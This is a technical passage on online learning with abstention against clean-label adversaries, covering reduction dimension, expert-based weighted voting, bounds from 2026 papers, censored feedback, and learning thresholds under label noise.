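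For linear classifiers (halfspaces) in p dimensions, D is at most of order p²ℓ. In the plane, the ways halfspaces can label a set of points depend only on the orientation of each triple, meaning whether the path from the first point through the second to the third turns left or right. Each orientation is the sign of a polynomial in the points' coordinates. The ℓ labelled points have only 2ℓ coordinates, and Warren's 1968 theorem limits how many sign combinations polynomials in so few variables can have.

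For classes of VC dimension 1, D is about ℓ. Yu and Blanchard know of no natural class with finite VC dimension and infinite reduction dimension. They state a bound of 4p + 1 for rectangles in p dimensions, regardless of ℓ, but this is too low even for intervals. If the learner fixes label 0 on ℓ of the n points, each choice of those ℓ points leaves a different version space, so the number of version spaces grows at least as fast as n^ℓ.

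### A short description of the clean expert

In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues kept this plan but replaced the weak learners and the way of combining them. Their analysis follows one *expert* whose stored points are all clean.

This expert divides its stored points into blocks. On each block, it computes the weighted shattering potential from the known-distribution setting, but replaces the probability ρₖ with the share of k-point sets that the version space shatters. For each possible label of a new point, it computes the fraction of the potential that would remain and averages this fraction over the blocks. If both averages are above about three quarters, it abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label that has the higher average.

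Each mistake lowers the geometric mean of the block potentials by more than a sixteenth. The expert therefore makes at most about 15.5 · d · ln T mistakes, which is about 640 for halfspaces in the plane over a million rounds. With N points in each block, the expert abstains on a new clean point with probability of order d/N.

Like AbstainBoost, the learner has to try every possibility, which would require far too many experts if each had to specify all its stored points. Blanchard and colleagues shorten the description by sampling. The average for a label is the weighted share of the currently shattered sets that would stay shattered if the new point had that label. A sample of these sets estimates that share to within 1/64 for every possible new point and both labels at once. The sample size needed is of order D, up to a logarithmic factor, however many points the expert has stored.

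The version space changes after each mistake, so the expert needs a new sample each time. An expert's full description is therefore a starting round and one short list of sets for each mistake it might make. The learner runs an expert for every possible combination of lists, so it doesn't have to find the right ones.

### A weighted vote

All experts start with equal weight. The learner picks a small share κ, such as 1%, and combines their answers as follows.

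1. If the experts that answer 0 hold less than a share κ of the total weight, and so do those that answer 1, the learner abstains. It then slightly raises the weight of every expert that answered.
2. Otherwise, the learner gives the answer with more weight behind it. When the true label arrives, it halves the weight of every expert that was wrong.

When the learner makes a mistake, experts holding at least a share κ of the weight were also wrong, so the total weight falls by at least a fraction κ/2. When the learner abstains, the total rises very little, because the experts that answered hold little weight. If the clean expert was among them, its share of the total grows. The learner therefore cannot abstain too often when the clean expert answers, since that expert's weight cannot exceed the total.

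If there are L experts and the clean one makes at most M mistakes, the learner makes on the order of (M + log L)/κ mistakes. It abstains on at most 8κT more clean points than the clean expert does. For the same order of extra abstentions, AbstainBoost's method of combining weak learners makes on the order of (M + log T) · (log L)²/κ mistakes. If M is 100, L is 10¹⁰⁰ and T is a million, the numerator is about six million for AbstainBoost's method and 330 for this learner.

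The clean expert would also lose clean points if it abstained until it had stored a large sample. So it starts with a small sample and restarts with twice as many stored points each time the number of clean points doubles.

### The bounds of February and November

The table shows the guarantees against adaptive adversaries from Yu and Blanchard (February 2026) and Blanchard and colleagues (November), without constant factors. The November learner allows any a from 0 to 1, while the February learner allows only values up to 1/3.

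| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | T^(3a) | Tᵃ + d² · D · log⁴ T |
| False abstentions | d² · (D log D + log T)^(2/3) · log T · T^(1−a) | d² · D · log⁴ T · T^(1−a) |
| Mistakes, linear classifiers | T^(3a) | Tᵃ + p⁵ · log⁵ T |
| False abstentions, linear classifiers | p^4.67 · T^(1−a), also without logarithms | p⁵ · log⁵ T · T^(1−a) |

D differs between the two columns because it depends on how many mistakes can shape the version space. That number is at most about 5d² · ln T in February and 15.5 · d · ln T in November.

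When the two kinds of error are balanced, they grow as √T for linear classifiers, down from T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and factors of p. This also improves on the T^(2/3) of Edelman and Goel for halfspaces in the plane. The lower bound for oblivious adversaries also applies to adaptive ones, so no learner can achieve a smaller power of T for general classes of finite reduction dimension.

The remaining factors are large. For p = 2 and a million rounds, p⁵ · log⁵ T is about 16 million, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a stream of that length. Over a trillion rounds, still ignoring constants, it allows mistakes on about 2% of the stream and about as many false abstentions.

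By November 2026, nobody had proved a comparable guarantee for classes with finite VC dimension but no bound on the reduction dimension. Yu and Blanchard expect finite VC dimension to be enough. They say a proof still needs a learner that starts with a modest number of points it knows to be clean and can withstand an adversary who has seen them. A vote over all candidate sets of clean points would then complete the proof.

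### When abstaining hides the label

In the *censored* model, the learner sees the true label only if it answers. A hospital is in this position if it refers difficult scans elsewhere and nobody reports the results back. The KWIK model has the opposite rule, under which the learner sees the label only if it abstains.

Under censoring, the disagreement-based learner fails even for thresholds. It starts without labels, so it is uncertain about practically every point. It abstains on the first point, sees no label, and is just as uncertain about the second, so it abstains for the whole stream. A learner in this model has to risk mistakes to learn anything.

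If the clean distribution is known, the learner with the weighted shattering potential already updates its version space only after a mistake. A mistake always reveals the label, so the learner's bounds stay the same.

The weighted history learner, however, uses the label from every round. If it stored only the points whose labels it saw, its history would contain exactly the points on which it chose to answer. Those choices depend on earlier rounds, so the same clean points in a different order could produce a different history. The replay argument would then fail even against an oblivious adversary.

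Blanchard and colleagues solve this by storing the points without their labels. The learner sees every point, so abstaining doesn't affect what it stores. It also keeps a version space, which it updates only after mistakes. The potential is a sum over all sets of stored points that this version space shatters, weighted by age as before, and the learner uses the three-quarters rule to decide when to answer.

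The version space still depends on the order of the clean points, because the order affects which mistakes the learner makes. The proof must therefore cover every version space that could arise. If m mistakes determine the version space, there are about Tᵐ possibilities, and covering them all adds a term proportional to m · log T to the bound on false abstentions at each step. Over the whole stream, m could be of order √(dT), which would make this term far too large.

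The learner therefore restarts at regular intervals. It keeps the stored points but discards its past mistakes and returns to the full class. For d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = √(d/T), it restarts about every 44,000 rounds, and at most about 1,900 mistakes can shape the version space between restarts. Each restart can add on the order of d · log T mistakes. With this spacing, the restarts together add on the order of βT mistakes, the same order as the learner's existing bound. In the example, the limit on mistakes is about 44,000, roughly twice the limit when all labels are visible.

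The expected number of false abstentions is of order

d/β + d · log³ T.

The second term is due to the missing labels. Its three factors of log T come from the number of mistakes between restarts, the number of rounds in which each could have occurred, and the sum of the chance of abstention over all clean points. In the example, d/β is about 3,200 and d · log³ T is about 26,000, so the second term dominates on a stream of a million rounds. With d = 10 and β = √(d/T), the two terms become equal at a little under a billion rounds. On much longer streams, the learner has the same rate as with full feedback.

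This proof also requires the clean points to be independent draws from one distribution, whereas it was enough for them to be in random order when the learner saw every label. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether this is enough here too.

Against adaptive adversaries, withheld labels worsen the learner's guarantee by at most a constant factor. An expert may need a label from a round in which the learner abstained, so each expert's description also includes a guess at which rounds it will get wrong and what the correct labels are. One of these guesses is right, and it adds little to the clean expert's description because that expert makes few mistakes.

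### What a clean label means when labels are random

When labels can be wrong, the difference between a clean-label adversary and one who falsifies labels is less obvious. In 2025, Heinzler proposed defining a clean-label adversary as one who chooses a point but not its label, which is drawn with the same probabilities as for a clean point at the same location. If noise flips 10% of labels, it flips an injected point's label with probability 10%, and the adversary cannot choose which labels flip. Under this definition, the adversary also cannot inject points in regions where clean points never fall, because the label probabilities are undefined there.

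Under Heinzler's definition, a point's label probabilities cannot depend on who chose the point. This rules out the example behind the √η barrier for test sets seen in advance, in which one number's label was always wrong in training and always right in the test set.

Heinzler also counts mistakes differently, subtracting the target's wrong answers from the learner's, with both measured against the noisy labels. A learner that always agrees with the target therefore has a count of zero, however noisy the labels are.

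### Thresholds with noisy labels

A single label flipped by noise can make the usual disagreement-based learner rule out the target. For instance, this happens when the target threshold is 0.37 and a point at 0.80 receives label 0 instead of 1.

In Heinzler's version, the learner waits for more evidence. Heinzler assumes that the learner knows the clean distribution and that noise flips each label with the same known probability η < 1/2. The learner still answers outside the disagreement region and abstains inside it, but it updates the version space as follows.

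1. Divide the disagreement region into three parts that are equally likely under the clean distribution.
2. Wait until M = 16 · ln T/(1 − 2η)² points have arrived in the middle part.
3. Compute each remaining threshold's error rate on those M points, and drop every threshold whose rate exceeds the lowest by more than Δ = (1 − 2η)/2.

With η = 10% and a million rounds, M is about 345 and Δ is 0.4. Suppose clean points are spread evenly, the disagreement region runs from 0.30 to 0.60, and the target is 0.37. The middle part runs from 0.40 to 0.50, and every point in it has true label 1. Noise flips about 35 of the 345 labels, so the target mismatches about 35 observed labels, while any threshold above 0.50 mismatches the other 310. The learner drops every threshold above 0.50, which shrinks the region by at least a third.

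If the learner counted points anywhere in the region, an adversary could place them all next to 0.30, where they would rule out almost no thresholds. Points in the middle part are useful wherever they fall. Even if the target lies among them, at least half are on one side of it, and those count against every threshold in the outer part on that side. An adversary who injects points into the middle part only makes the next update happen sooner.

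Heinzler states a bound of one expected mistake, and of

6M · ln(T/(12M) + 3/2) / ln(3/2) + 1

expected false abstentions, which is of order log² T. In the example, this is about 28,000, or 2.8% of the stream, compared with at most 29 when there is no noise.

The proof does not justify its constants, because it treats a threshold that differs from the target on just over half of the M points as if it differed on all of them. With the stated Δ, such a threshold survives about half the time. A smaller Δ and a larger M should fix this without changing the order log² T.

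The proof also assumes that all points are fixed before noise is added to the labels, and an adversary who sees the noisy labels can exploit this. Suppose η is 30%, so Δ is 0.2, and the target lies to the left of the middle part. The adversary injects a point in the middle part. If its noisy label is 0, the adversary injects the next point further right, and otherwise further left, halving the remaining gap each time. After M points, a threshold in the gap fits every noisy label, while the target is wrong on about 30% of them, so the learner drops the target. From then on, the adversary can submit points just to the right of the target, where all the remaining thresholds agree on the wrong label.

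The same analysis covers Massart noise with flip probabilities of at most η if the adversary can't react to the noise. Heinzler gives no bounds for the agnostic setting or for *Tsybakov noise*, in which the chance of a flip can come arbitrarily close to 1/2, as long as this is rare.

The method relies on the order of points along a line. Heinzler suggests that it could extend to other classes of VC dimension 1, which have a similar tree ordering, but richer classes would need a learner that sometimes answers inside the disagreement region. The thesis sketches such a learner, based on the level-based algorithm, but does not bound its mistakes. Each mistake shrinks the version space immediately when labels are always right, but with noise the learner may need hundreds of labels before it can safely rule out any hypothesis, and it can keep making mistakes until then.
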